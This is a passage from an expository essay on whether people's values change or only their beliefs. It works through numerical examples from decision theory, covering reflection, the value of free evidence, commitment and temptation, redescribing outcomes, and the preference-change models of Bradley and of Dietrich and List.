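Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees what the boxes contain before anyone opens them. If A is empty, taking both is worth 1 and taking only A is worth 0. If A is full, taking both is worth 11 and taking only A is worth 10. She knew in advance that she would come to rank taking both higher. She valued taking both at 2 beforehand, but if she thought she was equally likely to make either choice, its two possible later values average 6. She has wanted only money throughout. The values differ because the 2 depends on how likely A is to be full given that she takes both, while the 6 depends on how likely A is to be full overall. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, uses the overall probability from the start and so avoids the mismatch.

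*Desire Reflection*, a blog post, questions whether this is a problem for evidential decision theory. It sketches a proof that anyone who satisfies van Fraassen's principle also satisfies the principle for desires. But the proof uses a different version of the principle for desires, which says that X's desirability now, on the supposition that its desirability will later be x, must be x. Mary satisfies this version, because taking both is already worth 1 to her on the supposition that she will find A empty. Researchers who want to use predictable drift as evidence of changing values therefore have to decide which version to test. Preferably, they would also avoid situations in which someone's choice is evidence about facts that the choice can't affect.

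### Forgetting that looks like learning

The average can also stay the same when someone isn't learning. *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* (Spohn, 2009) describes two decisions with the same utilities. In one, a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease and must decide whether to be treated. In the other, a traveller knows that tomorrow's train leaves at either 8 or 11, with equal probability, and must decide when to go to the station.

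| | Ill, or train at 8 | Well, or train at 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept treatment, or go early | 2 | −2 |
| Refuse treatment, or go late | −10 | 2 |

With no further information, the first row is worth 0 and the second −4. The patient can take a free test, which has a 25% chance of showing that he is ill, a 25% chance of showing that he is well and a 50% chance of showing nothing. The traveller has a poor memory. Unless he writes the times down, he has a 25% chance of waking up sure that the train leaves at 8, a 25% chance of waking up sure that it leaves at 11 and a 50% chance of remembering both times. In each story, the later probabilities average 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, as before.

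The patient should take the test, which makes his decision worth 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. If the time the traveller forgets is unrelated to when the train leaves, not writing the times down is worth 0.25 × (−4) = −1, because he may go late for no good reason.

Spohn uses the stories to argue that economists' usual models leave something out, since the same model fits both cases but the sensible choices differ. But the model fits the train story rather badly, because in Spohn's numbers a traveller who wakes up sure of 8 is always right, which is not how forgetting normally works. The stricter version of reflection separates the two stories. A patient who supposes that the test will make him certain he is well should, on that supposition, already be certain of it, while a traveller who supposes that he will wake up sure of 11 should still give 11 only a 50% chance.

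### Keeping to a plan

Before the review comes out, Dana can plan what to do in either case. Her usual restaurant is worth 5 whatever the review says.

| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| New restaurant whatever the review says | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6 |
| Usual restaurant whatever the review says | 5 |
| New if favourable, usual if unfavourable | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 |
| Usual if favourable, new if unfavourable | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4 |

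Dana finds the best plan by picking the best act for each possible review, using the probabilities she would have after reading it. If she conditions and her utilities don't change, she will have those same probabilities on Friday and rank the acts the same way. So she will carry out the plan, which makes her dynamically consistent.

The smoker who planned to abstain and then lit up reversed their ranking without any new information. In other cases, we have to know what the plan allowed for. If Dana tells us on Monday that she will try the new restaurant but goes to her usual one on Saturday, she may have read an unfavourable review. We would need to ask her on Monday what she would do after each review, and then find out which one she read.

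Even if she breaks a detailed plan, her values may not have changed. Say she had planned to try the new restaurant even after a lukewarm review, because there would still be a 55% chance that the chef was good, which would make the restaurant worth 5.5. When the review appears, she overreacts and lowers the chance to 40%. The new restaurant is now worth 4, so she goes to the usual one, although a good dinner is worth as much to her as before.

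Someone whose values have changed may also keep to the plan. Spohn contrasts two ways of dealing with a foreseen change of preference. A sophisticated chooser works out what she will want later and takes it into account now. A resolute chooser decides now and then does what she decided, whatever she wants by then. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as reasonable. If Dana is resolute and loses her taste for adventurous food on Friday, she may still go to the new restaurant on Saturday.

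### Free information

The table of plans also shows what the review is worth. Without it, Dana's best option is the new restaurant, which is worth 6. If she can read the review first, she can expect 7, so she should be willing to give up to one unit of utility to read it.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by conditioning never expects to do worse by getting free evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the result to earlier work, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

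The proof applies the no-drift condition to the act that would be best without the evidence, which for Dana is going to the new restaurant. She could read the review and go there anyway, and by the no-drift condition this would be worth 6 on average, just as it is today. Since she could also do something better after an unfavourable review, reading it cannot make her worse off on average, and it may make her better off. A review that could move her probability only to 0.65 or 0.55 would be useless but harmless, since she would go to the new restaurant in either case.

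By the same reasoning, a pure learner never pays to remove an option. If Dana's usual restaurant closed, the value of her decision would fall from 7 to 6. Having an extra option that she doesn't use does not lower that value.

Someone who expects her values to change has a reason to break both rules. For example, a woman who loves meat may refuse to watch a film about farms because she expects it to make her care about animals in a new way, which would lead her to eat dinners she now considers worse. If she expected the film only to teach her facts relevant to the values she already has, she would not have this reason to refuse.

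But an agent can refuse for many other reasons. Good's proof assumes that looking has no drawbacks of its own and doesn't affect the facts on which the results of her acts depend. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls his conclusion, stated without such conditions, "clearly false". The film may be upsetting to watch. The review may give away the chef's surprise dessert and make the dinner less good. People like Salonia's investor, who avoids a banking app when the market is down, care about what they believe as well as what happens.

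An agent may also refuse free evidence because its beliefs or desires are vague. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not extend to agents who can't give exact probabilities or utilities, at least under the existing theories of how such agents should decide. Uncertainty about the evidence itself is less of a problem. If Dana only half hears the review on the radio, she can't condition on what it said, but she can revise her probabilities using Jeffrey's rule. Graves (1989) proved in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* that free information still can't have negative expected value for someone who follows that rule.

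### Tying one's own hands

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz studied people who know that their preferences will change. The oldest example is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew what the sirens' song would make him want. Or suppose that today Eli would rather eat fruit than cake tomorrow, and values the fruit at 6 and the cake at 4. He also knows that tomorrow he will want the cake more. If he keeps both in the house, he will eat the cake, so having both is worth 4 to him today. Having only fruit is worth 6, so he would give up as much as 2 units of value to keep the cake out of the house.

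David Kreps, another economist, described people who want the opposite. Suppose Eli has no idea which he will prefer tomorrow. The one he prefers will be worth 6 to him, and the other will be worth 2. Having only fruit is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and having both to choose from is worth 6. A person with Kreps's preference for flexibility, as it is known, never prefers a smaller set of options to a larger one that contains it.

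A preference for flexibility isn't evidence of stable tastes. Eli may want both foods available because he doesn't know whether the fruit will be ripe, or because his tastes change from day to day and he is happy for tomorrow's tastes to decide what he eats tomorrow. He has a reason to commit himself in advance only if today's values conflict with tomorrow's.

Spohn gives an example of each attitude. A man excited by a brochure for a €3,000 holiday decides to sleep on it, knowing that he may wake up not wanting to go. A tourist who doesn't want the €20 street souvenirs decides not to listen to the sellers, in case they talk him into buying one. Both foresee that their preferences may reverse, but only the tourist protects his present preference. Spohn suggests that the difference depends on whether people think they will be in a better or worse position to judge later.

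Some people also commit themselves although their preferences are stable. In 2001, Gul and Pesendorfer proposed a theory of temptation in which each option has a value u, which guides a person who isn't being tempted, and a temptation value v. Neither changes over time. The value of a set of options is

highest u + v in the set − highest v in the set

The person chooses the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the highest v available minus the v of the option chosen. Suppose fruit has a u of 6 and a v of 0, and cake has a u of 4 and a v of either 3 or 1.

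| | Only fruit | Fruit and cake | Choice from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strotz's agent | 6 | 4 | cake |
| Cake tempts with v = 3 | 6 | 4 | cake |
| Cake tempts with v = 1 | 6 | 5 | fruit |

The first two rows are identical, so we can't tell from them whether Eli will change his mind about the cake or has the same preferences throughout and gives in. The last row is more informative. Resisting the cake is unpleasant, so Eli would pay to get rid of it even though he would never eat it. Strotz's agent wouldn't pay to remove an option he knew he wouldn't choose.

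People may also want fewer options because they don't trust their own beliefs. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) discusses an agent, proposed by Larry Epstein, that is tempted to update its beliefs in a way that departs from Bayes's theorem. This agent may prefer a smaller set of options even if its tastes are fixed and known. Someone who expects to pick the wrong item by accident also has a reason to remove the worse ones.

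A commitment reveals only the changes that a person foresees. If Eli doesn't expect to want the cake, he won't pay to avoid it. The businessman who devoted himself to charity after a plane crash would have had no reason to lock up his money beforehand. We could detect unforeseen changes by comparing how much people valued an option in advance with whether they later used it. If Eli thought that having cake as an alternative to fruit was worth nothing, but then ate the cake, he failed to predict his own choice. His values may have changed, or he may have learned that the fruit was rotten.

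### Learning one's taste or acquiring a new one

An agent whose tastes really change can therefore keep to plans, welcome free information and prefer more options, just as a pure learner does. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, looked for a difference in how often people choose each option over time. They compared two kinds of agent, both of which look ahead and correctly judge the chances of what they will want later. In what they call Bayesian evolving utility, the agent's tastes can change in almost any way. In Bayesian evolving beliefs, which Duraj calls gradual learning, the agent has a fixed taste but doesn't fully know it, and acts on its current best estimate:

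utility of an item now = expected value of its true utility, given what the agent knows now

If we observe a crowd of customers only once, and some buy coffee while others buy tea, the two theories fit their choices equally well. If we observe them over more than one period, we can use the no-drift condition to tell the theories apart.

Suppose a customer has to order today what she will drink this week and next week. She currently estimates that coffee is worth 6 to her and tea 5. If she is only learning, she expects the same values next week. Leaving aside discounting, two weeks of coffee are worth 12, two weeks of tea 10, and coffee followed by tea 11. Frick and colleagues show that a gradual learner never commits to switching if she could instead order either drink for both weeks. A customer who expects coffee to be worth only 4 next week would order coffee and then tea, since this is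 worth 11 and two weeks of either drink only 10. The customer has to commit in advance because a learner who could choose again next week might well switch after finding out more.

Someone whose values never change might still order coffee and then tea because they like variety. Frick and colleagues rule out a taste for variety by assuming that the value of each week's drink doesn't depend on the other week's. Their main model also leaves out any effect of past consumption on present tastes, though they say it can be extended to include habits and learning by trying things. Without that extension, it wouldn't suit Stigler and Becker's music lover.

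Another test doesn't require anyone to commit. If some customers choose coffee over tea, and we later offer them the same two drinks, a gradual learner must have some chance of choosing coffee again. Today the learner estimates that coffee is better than tea by some positive amount. The average of tomorrow's possible estimates must equal today's, so they can't all be negative.

This condition is easy to satisfy. Imagine that 99 out of 100 coffee drinkers switch to tea. Learning can explain this if all 100 had valued coffee 1 unit more than tea, then 99 found out that it was worth 1 unit less and one found out that it was worth 199 units more. The average is still 1 unit more, since 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. Most of us would doubt that anyone could like coffee that much, but to rule it out, we would need to measure how strong the drinkers' preferences were as well as which drink they chose.

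The offer also has to be limited to two options, such as two drinks. Suppose a group of people have never eaten curry and don't know whether they will like it mild or hot. Whichever suits them will be worth 10 and the other 0, while a medium curry is worth 6 either way. At first, mild and hot are each worth 5 on average, so everyone orders medium. Once they know their taste, nobody orders medium again. The whole group gave up medium purely because of what they learned. If the restaurant offered only medium and mild, about half would still order medium.

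Duraj extends the theory to agents who are also uncertain about facts that the observer can later check, such as whether a new employee did the job well. For gradual learning, he requires that postponing two options by one period doesn't change how the agent ranks them today. A customer who now prefers coffee to tea for this week must also now prefer coffee for next week. He also shows how to tell when someone has finished learning about a taste. For example, an investor who knows how much risk she likes will make predictable choices among investments whose odds don't depend on the market. In his model, a taste that has become certain stays certain. If her choices among the same investments settled for several years and then changed, gradual learning could not explain the change.

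These tests need a lot of data. The observer has to know how often people make each choice after each history of earlier choices, which means following a large population or watching one person face the same series of decisions many times. Frick and colleagues also need some of the options to be gambles, and they need a pair of outcomes that everyone always ranks the same way, such as more money and less money.

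Another difficulty is that earlier choices affect which options people have later. Parents who choose a school with its own after-school programme never face the choice that parents at another school face, and they may differ from those parents in other ways. If the school with the programme admits children by lottery, the observer can look at the parents who lost to learn what parents who wanted that school would have chosen elsewhere.

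Some of the conditions require that a choice never occurs, but in real data nearly every choice occurs occasionally. Economists often allow for this by adding a random bonus or penalty to the value of each action, which can make the modelled agents look irrational. Frick and colleagues consider a student who can choose between two PhD programmes before or after visiting them. Waiting is free, so a pure learner waits. In a widely used type of model, more than half of the students decide early, because choosing between the programmes brings a random bonus and they would rather have it sooner. A researcher who fitted such a model could mistake this side effect of the noise for a wish to avoid information.

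### Possibilities that nobody had considered

Duraj assumes that agents never encounter a possibility they hadn't allowed for, but people often do. Suppose Dana plans to go to the new restaurant if the review is favourable. It is, but it mentions that Saturday is karaoke night. Dana had never thought of this, and she would hate it, so she stays away.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø developed a theory of awareness growth for cases like this. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it must take some probability away from the old ones but keep their ratios the same. We can isolate the effect of awareness by ignoring what the review said about the chef. Dana gave a good chef a probability of 0.6 and a bad chef 0.4. If she now gives an evening ruined by karaoke a probability of 0.25, she has 0.45 left for a good chef without karaoke and 0.30 for a bad one, which is still a ratio of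 3 to 2. If ruined evenings are worth 0, the new restaurant is now worth 4.5, and her usual one is better.

Karni and Vierø call this reverse Bayesianism, because conditioning would undo the change: if Dana learned that there was no karaoke, she would return to 0.6 and 0.4. Conditioning can't produce the original change, since she had never given karaoke any probability. So she isn't strictly a pure learner, but a defender of fixed values can accept this, because she likes good food and hates karaoke as much as she always did.

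Awareness growth can explain why Dana abandoned her plan. It can't explain why someone would expect the new restaurant to be worth 8 on average by Friday, because people can't base a forecast on a possibility they haven't thought of. It also gives Dana no reason to change how she ranks gambles over familiar outcomes. If she started to demand better odds in gambles that don't involve karaoke, as the woman with the paralysed husband did in gambles over money, her new awareness wouldn't explain the change.

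## Does redescribing the options make the claim impossible to refute?

Dana's change of plan stopped looking odd when she learned that Saturday was karaoke night, because "dinner at the new restaurant" had been too coarse a description of what she was choosing. Defenders of fixed values can redescribe the options in this way whenever someone's choices seem to reverse, since some detail always differs between an earlier choice and a later one. If they can add any detail they like, no reversal can count against their claim.

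### The rescue, step by step

After a bout of gallstones, a person may start to choose food because it is healthy and stop caring whether it tastes rich. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give this as an example of a change in what matters to someone. Suppose that Finn, one such patient, used to choose chocolate cake over an oatcake and now does the opposite.

Dietrich and List also describe, and reject, a strategy for explaining such a switch without any change of values. With some invented numbers, it goes like this:

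1. Describe the outcomes more finely. "Finn eats chocolate cake" becomes "Finn eats chocolate cake and feels fine" and "Finn eats chocolate cake and is in pain".
2. Give Finn fixed utilities for the finer outcomes, say 10 for the cake without pain, −10 for the cake with pain, and 6 for the oatcake.
3. Treat the original option as a gamble over the finer outcomes, and attribute the switch to a change in the probabilities.

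Before his illness, Finn thought chocolate cake had a 5% chance of causing him pain, so it was worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. Now he thinks the chance is 40%, so the cake is worth 2, and he takes the oatcake.

This explanation is probably right, because people seldom care about goods for their own sake. In an example from an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture.

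But suppose Finn's doctors cure him and convince him that rich food is now safe, and he still takes the oatcake. The defender can add his history to the outcome, and say that chocolate cake has always been worth only 4 to anyone who remembers being ill after eating it. If Finn then goes back to chocolate cake for a day, the defender can add his mood. If his mood was the same, there is still the date:

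| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finn's choice | chocolate cake | oatcake | chocolate cake |
| Utility of chocolate cake on that day | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of an oatcake on that day | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These utilities never change. "Chocolate cake on Monday", for example, is worth 1 to Finn on every day of his life. We can assign unchanging utilities to any sequence of choices by giving 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to whatever they turned down. This works because no outcome appears in more than one choice, so no two choices can conflict.

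We can also explain away the results of the tests in earlier sections by redescribing the options. When Ann and Ben swapped their umbrella choices, we inferred that a threshold had moved. But if an umbrella on Monday and an umbrella on Tuesday are different goods, Ann and Ben may each have had a separate threshold for each day all along. A broken plan requires only slightly more redescription. The smoker who meant to abstain on Tuesday and then smoked ranked the same Tuesday cigarette one way when planning and another when choosing, so the description of the outcome must also include the day on which the smoker makes the choice.

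### Which differences count?

To limit redescription, the philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Decision theorists usually regard such circular preferences as irrational. Maurice replies that staying at home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore treats staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. Broome's principle allows this if it is rational to care about cowardice. If we could distinguish outcomes without any such justification, we could redescribe any circular preferences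 as non-circular, and the rule against them would prohibit nothing.

The principle lets us count cake with pain and cake without it as different outcomes. We could reasonably do the same for cake eaten by someone with bad memories. A different date alone doesn't seem to be enough, so if nothing else differed between Monday and Tuesday, Finn faced the same two outcomes on both days. Then either his values changed or he was indifferent between the cakes.

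Anyone who uses this principle has to judge what it is rational to care about, which economists have traditionally been unwilling to do. Broome thought they had to, because he argued, as Dietrich and List report, that if rationality requires only consistency, it imposes hardly any constraints at all. An economist who refuses to criticise tastes has no grounds for objecting, for example, to a special taste for oatcakes on 6 October.

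The principle can also mislead us about whether values have changed. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who dislikes pain as much as anyone, except that he doesn't care about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. His attitude is irrational but stable. If we refused to distinguish pain on Tuesdays from pain on other days, we would have to conclude that his choices were inconsistent or that his values kept changing.

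It may matter more here whether the finer outcome can happen again. "Lemonade in hot weather" can happen every summer. "Oatcake on a Tuesday" can happen every week, so a defender who appeals to it predicts that Finn will take the oatcake next Tuesday too. "Oatcake on 6 October" of a particular year can't happen again, so a defender who appeals to a fixed preference for it predicts nothing.

Another objection to very fine outcomes is psychological. Strohmaier and Messerli argue that people's minds cannot hold preferences over every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be. Someone who faces a finer choice for the first time may have to form a new preference. On this view, Finn had no opinion about cake eaten by a cured gallstone patient until he became one, and we assigned that outcome its "fixed" utility only afterwards.

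### All changes and some belief

In its most general form, the value-stability claim is that for every change in choice, some change in belief or circumstances explains it. The philosopher of science John Watkins discussed such claims, known as all-and-some statements, in 1958. A famous example is "every event has some cause."

Stigler and Becker could not prove their thesis by explaining addiction and fashion, and a critic can't refute it by failing to find out what Finn learned. The thesis is like the claim that for every lock there is a key somewhere in the world. Opening ten locks doesn't prove that claim, because the eleventh may have no key. Failing to find a key to the eleventh doesn't refute it either, because the key may be somewhere we didn't look.

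The economist Lawrence Boland made this point in 1981 about the related claim that everyone maximises something. To refute it, a critic would have to show that some person was maximising nothing, which would mean ruling out everything the person might be maximising. Boland concluded that attacking the claim in this way was futile. He also insisted that it was not a tautology (a statement true because of its logical form), since it could still be false.

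Redescription gives us two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some fixed utility function over sufficiently fine outcomes fits Finn's choices. The table of ones and zeros proves this, and would do so even if Finn chose by tossing a coin. The second is that Finn switched because of something he came to believe or something in his circumstances, while his values stayed the same. This is a claim about Finn, and the fact that a fixed function can always be found doesn't support it.

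An irrefutable claim can still be useful as a rule for research. "Every event has some cause" encourages scientists to look for causes, as Stigler and Becker's thesis encourages economists to look for changes in prices and incomes. But such a rule gives no point at which to stop looking. The rival claim that every change in choice is explained by some change in values is also just as irrefutable. It would lead researchers to study illness, ageing and new friendships, where they might also find a great deal.

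We can make the claim refutable by limiting in advance what may explain a change in behavior. Suppose an economist agrees, before looking at a fall in smoking, that only prices, incomes, smoking bans and beliefs about health may explain it. If all four stayed the same and smoking fell anyway, this limited claim is false. The economist may then add a fifth explanation, such as the spread of video games, but the claim limited to four has still failed.

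### Bradley's three models

Bradley's three models, introduced briefly in the first section, show what a defender of fixed values has to give up if conditioning can't explain a change. All three use Jeffrey's theory, with its probabilities P and desirabilities V.

The most general one, which Bradley calls generalised conditioning, starts with some change in the agent's attitudes to a set of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the formulas for the agent's new attitude to any other proposition X:

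P_new(X) = sum over i of P(X given Aᵢ) × P_new(Aᵢ)

V_new(X) = sum over i of [V(X and Aᵢ) + V_new(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P_new(Aᵢ given X)

The part in square brackets is the old desirability of X together with Aᵢ, plus however much more desirable Aᵢ has become. We can get the other models by leaving things out. If the desirabilities of the Aᵢ stay the same, the last two terms in the brackets cancel:

V_new(X) = sum over i of V(X and Aᵢ) × P_new(Aᵢ given X)

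This is Bradley's Jeffrey conditioning model, in which the agent's probabilities may shift but its fundamental desires don't. If one of the propositions, A, also becomes certain, we are left with the classical model of learning (apart from a constant that we could subtract from every desirability without affecting any preference):

P_new(X) = P(X given A)

V_new(X) = V(X and A)

We can also keep the probabilities fixed and let only the desirabilities of the Aᵢ change. The formula then becomes

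V_new(X) = V(X) + sum over i of [V_new(Aᵢ) − V(Aᵢ)] × P(Aᵢ given X)

Each of the models can explain why Finn switched to the oatcake. Chocolate cake was worth 9 to him before and the oatcake 6.

| Model | What changed | Chocolate cake | Oatcake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | a test proves that rich food gives him pain | −10 | 6 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | his probability that it does so rises from 5% to 40%, though he is certain of nothing new | 2 | 6 |
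| Generalised conditioning | eating healthily becomes 5 units more desirable | 9 | 11 |

In the last row, Finn's beliefs are the same as before. According to the formula, a cereal bar that he thinks has a 60% chance of being healthy should also gain 0.6 × 5 = 3 units, and his ranking of healthy foods should stay the same. Someone who says that Finn's values have changed could therefore turn out to be wrong.

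This works only if we say in advance which propositions the change started from. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Bradley showed that generalised conditioning can represent any change from one pair of probabilities and desirabilities to another, as long as we may choose the propositions. This is easiest to see when each proposition describes a single possible world, because the formula for V_new then merely repeats the new desirability we put in.

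So without further restrictions, a theory of changing values rules out no more than the table of ones and zeros did. Grüne-Yanoff would restrict it with a principle of conservatism, which tells agents to change no more of their preferences than they need to. In his example, a woman prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To be consistent, she has to change something else too, and three new rankings are possible:

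| New ranking | Comparisons that changed |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Bradley's formulas allow all of these rankings, but a conservative agent would reject the last. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson breaks ties like the one between the first two rows by letting some preferences change more readily than others. If the meal had shaken only the woman's opinion of Chinese food, she would keep her preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi and end up with the ranking in the top row. But Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff are advising people on how to revise their preferences, so we could use their rule to test for changes of value only if people actually followed it.

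Stigler and Becker suspected that assumptions about changes in taste were usually ad hoc, meaning that we make them only to save a theory and have no independent evidence for them. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley replies that the changes in belief we would need to keep tastes fixed "may well be as ad hoc as the assumptions about taste changes". This seems right about cases like Finn after his cure. We can check in his medical file whether he had gallstones, but nothing in it would show that he secretly doubts his doctors.

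There is a subtler difficulty about what exactly is supposed to stay fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli give Bradley's condition for unchanged fundamental desires as follows, for any two possible worlds w and w′:

V_new(w) ≥ V_new(w′) if and only if V(w) ≥ V(w′)

This requires only that the agent rank complete worlds in the same order as before. The walker who came to detest being wet still ranked the three kinds of walk in the same order. To count the walker's new dislike as a change of values, as we did, we also have to compare how strongly the walker preferred one kind of walk to another before and after.

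### Can information do all the work?

Dietrich and List think that the strategy of describing outcomes more finely and appealing to new information fails. They object that people's preferences don't change in the way that learning would require, and that the strategy attributes too much to people's minds.

An agent that changes only by conditioning on what it learns must already have been aware of every relevant outcome. A defender of fixed values can avoid this requirement by also letting the agent become aware of new outcomes, as we did for Dana and the karaoke.

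A pure learner also carries out its plans. Dietrich and List describe a man who doesn't trust himself to do so. He is fighting an alcohol addiction and stays out of a bar because he knows that once inside, he would give in to the tempting properties of wine. Suppose he values an evening at home at 5, juice in the bar at 8 and wine in the bar at 2. A pure learner with these values who expected to learn nothing new would go in and order juice.

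Here the defender has to refine the outcomes again. Perhaps drinking juice within reach of a glass of wine is miserable and worth only 4, while the wine is worth 4.5. The man should then stay at home, but if a friend drags him into the bar, he should drink the wine. His utilities are the same before and after he goes in, and he doesn't learn anything. These utilities are much like those in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory of temptation. So Dietrich and List's objection succeeds against a defender who relies on information alone, but not against one who can also refine the outcomes.

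Dietrich and List's other formal objection is that learning is often irreversible, because evidence permanently rules out some possibilities, whereas preferences can go back and forth. Learning can produce some reversals, as it did for the coffee drinker who read three conflicting studies. But suppose Finn always takes the oatcake at the hospital canteen and the chocolate cake at a café, and has switched twenty times. If learning explains this, he needs new information for every switch. Even if each piece of information could go only two ways, he must have allowed for more than a million possible sequences. Dietrich and List call this a combinatorial explosion. It makes the agent's mind enormously complicated in order to keep his preferences fixed, which is the main reason they find the strategy psychologically implausible.

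A defender could avoid the explosion by saying that Finn has always liked different cakes in different places. That theory is reasonable, and we can test it by taking him to another café.

The critics complain both that fixed values can't explain the man outside the bar and that they can explain anything. The first complaint applies if the defender settles on a list of outcomes before looking at the choices, because the claim then makes predictions, some of which are probably false. The second applies if the defender may extend the list afterwards, because the claim then makes no predictions. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that enough refinements and extra assumptions might satisfy the requirements of learning, but they expect the result to be less appealing than a model in which preferences change.

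### Salience

Dietrich and List's own theory develops the idea behind their example of the wine drinker who starts to care whether a wine is oaky. The properties that matter to an agent at a given time are motivationally salient, and the set of them, M, is the agent's motivational state. The agent also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and never changes. For any options x and y,

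the agent weakly prefers x to y in state M if and only if the properties in M that x has rank at least as high as the properties in M that y has

In their example, the options are four cakes, which are either sweet or plain and either healthy or unhealthy. The weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither.

| What matters to the agent | Ranking of the cakes |
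|---|---|
| sweetness and health | sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
| sweetness only | the two sweet cakes tie for first place |
| health only | the two healthy cakes tie for first place |
| neither | all four tie |

If Finn is choosing between a sweet, unhealthy chocolate cake and a plain, healthy oatcake, he takes the chocolate cake when only sweetness matters to him and the oatcake once health matters to him. He may have known all along which cake was healthier.

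The theory rests on two assumptions. The first is that an agent is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. The second is that when a new property becomes salient, the agent's preference between two options that both lack it doesn't change. Dietrich and List prove that, given a condition on which sets of properties can be salient, these assumptions hold exactly when a single weighing relation underlies all the agent's different rankings.

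Dietrich and List respond to the charge that letting an agent's motives shift in this way makes a theory seem even harder to refute than one with fixed values. To predict a choice, they add hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable contexts produce which states, and what the weighing relation is. A context could be an illness, a social role or the wording of a question. With these hypotheses, the theory predicts what the agent will choose in every context.

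Even one added assumption can be enough to make the claim refutable. Suppose that at most three properties can matter to anyone at once. Each option either has or lacks each property, so the agent can distinguish at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 levels of goodness. Someone who strictly ranked nine cakes would refute this version. Or suppose that the same state occurs in every context. Then the agent's preferences can never change, and the theory reduces to the standard one.

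This shows that the theory can have content, but Dietrich and List acknowledge that these are toy examples. If someone did rank nine cakes, we would probably decide that four properties can matter at once. Defenders of fixed values could likewise limit themselves to three hidden beliefs. The hypothesis that links motives to contexts is more promising. If we say beforehand that only a reminder of illness makes health salient in the experiment, we can remind some people and not others and see what they eat.

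A version of the theory that places options on dimensions, such as price and sweetness, is more restrictive. Dietrich and List show that, under two similar assumptions and with at least three dimensions that can affect the agent's preferences, each option's utility is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions. With ten dimensions, ten value functions therefore determine the rankings for all 1,024 possible sets of salient dimensions, which could otherwise have been unrelated to one another. If we have seen how someone chooses when only price matters, when only sweetness matters and so on, we can predict how they will choose when several of these matter together.

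But we can read the assumptions in two ways, and Dietrich and List leave the choice to the reader. If psychologists can find out what is salient to someone without looking at the choice in question, the assumptions are empirical claims that could be false. Otherwise, we can treat them as rules for identifying the salient dimensions. When someone isn't indifferent between two wines that match on every salient dimension, we conclude that another dimension must have been salient. The defender of fixed values treats outcomes the same way, concluding that we left something out of the description whatever happens.

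The weighing relation never changes, so Dietrich and List point out that we could call it the agent's real preference and say that only the agent's perception of the options varies. For example, a person who can't tell a caffè latte from an Australian flat white is indifferent between them, but may come to prefer one after learning to notice the difference. On this interpretation, Finn has always had the same preferences over cakes as he perceives them, but illness changed what he perceives. Dietrich and List consider this a more promising way to keep preferences stable than the appeal to information, and say that we may need psychology to decide between the two interpretations. By the definition we have been using, though, Finn's values did change, because he ranks fully described cakes differently, whatever he notices about them.

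Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that the weighing relation is as stable as the theory requires. They imagine a student called Paris, who likes courses taught by great professors and gives a negative weight to mathematics. Medicine has a great professor and little mathematics, while physics has a lot of mathematics and no great professor. Paris prefers medicine if one or both of these properties matter to her, and is indifferent if neither does. No change in which properties are salient to her can make her prefer physics, so if she became an ardent mathematician, the weighing relation itself would have to change. This example helps us test the theory, because it describes a change of preference that the theory rules out. We would have to know her weighing relation beforehand, and be sure that no other property of physics attracted her.

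### Is it simpler to keep values fixed?

If neither side can refute the other, we might choose the simpler explanation. Stigler and Becker claimed that no other approach had comparable generality and power. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model in which preferences can change is usually more general, since it includes fixed preferences as a special case. They suggest reading Stigler and Becker more charitably, as claiming that fixed tastes are general enough to explain everything and are also simpler and less ad hoc.

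Stigler and Becker keep their theory simple by using one utility function for a person's whole life, but they have to add euphoria, social distinction and several kinds of capital. Strohmaier and Messerli think that in some cases these extra assumptions will be more complicated than assuming a change of preference. They also warn others who think preferences change that it is "all too easy to postulate preference change", and that someone who explained fashion this way might never have noticed the role of social distinction.

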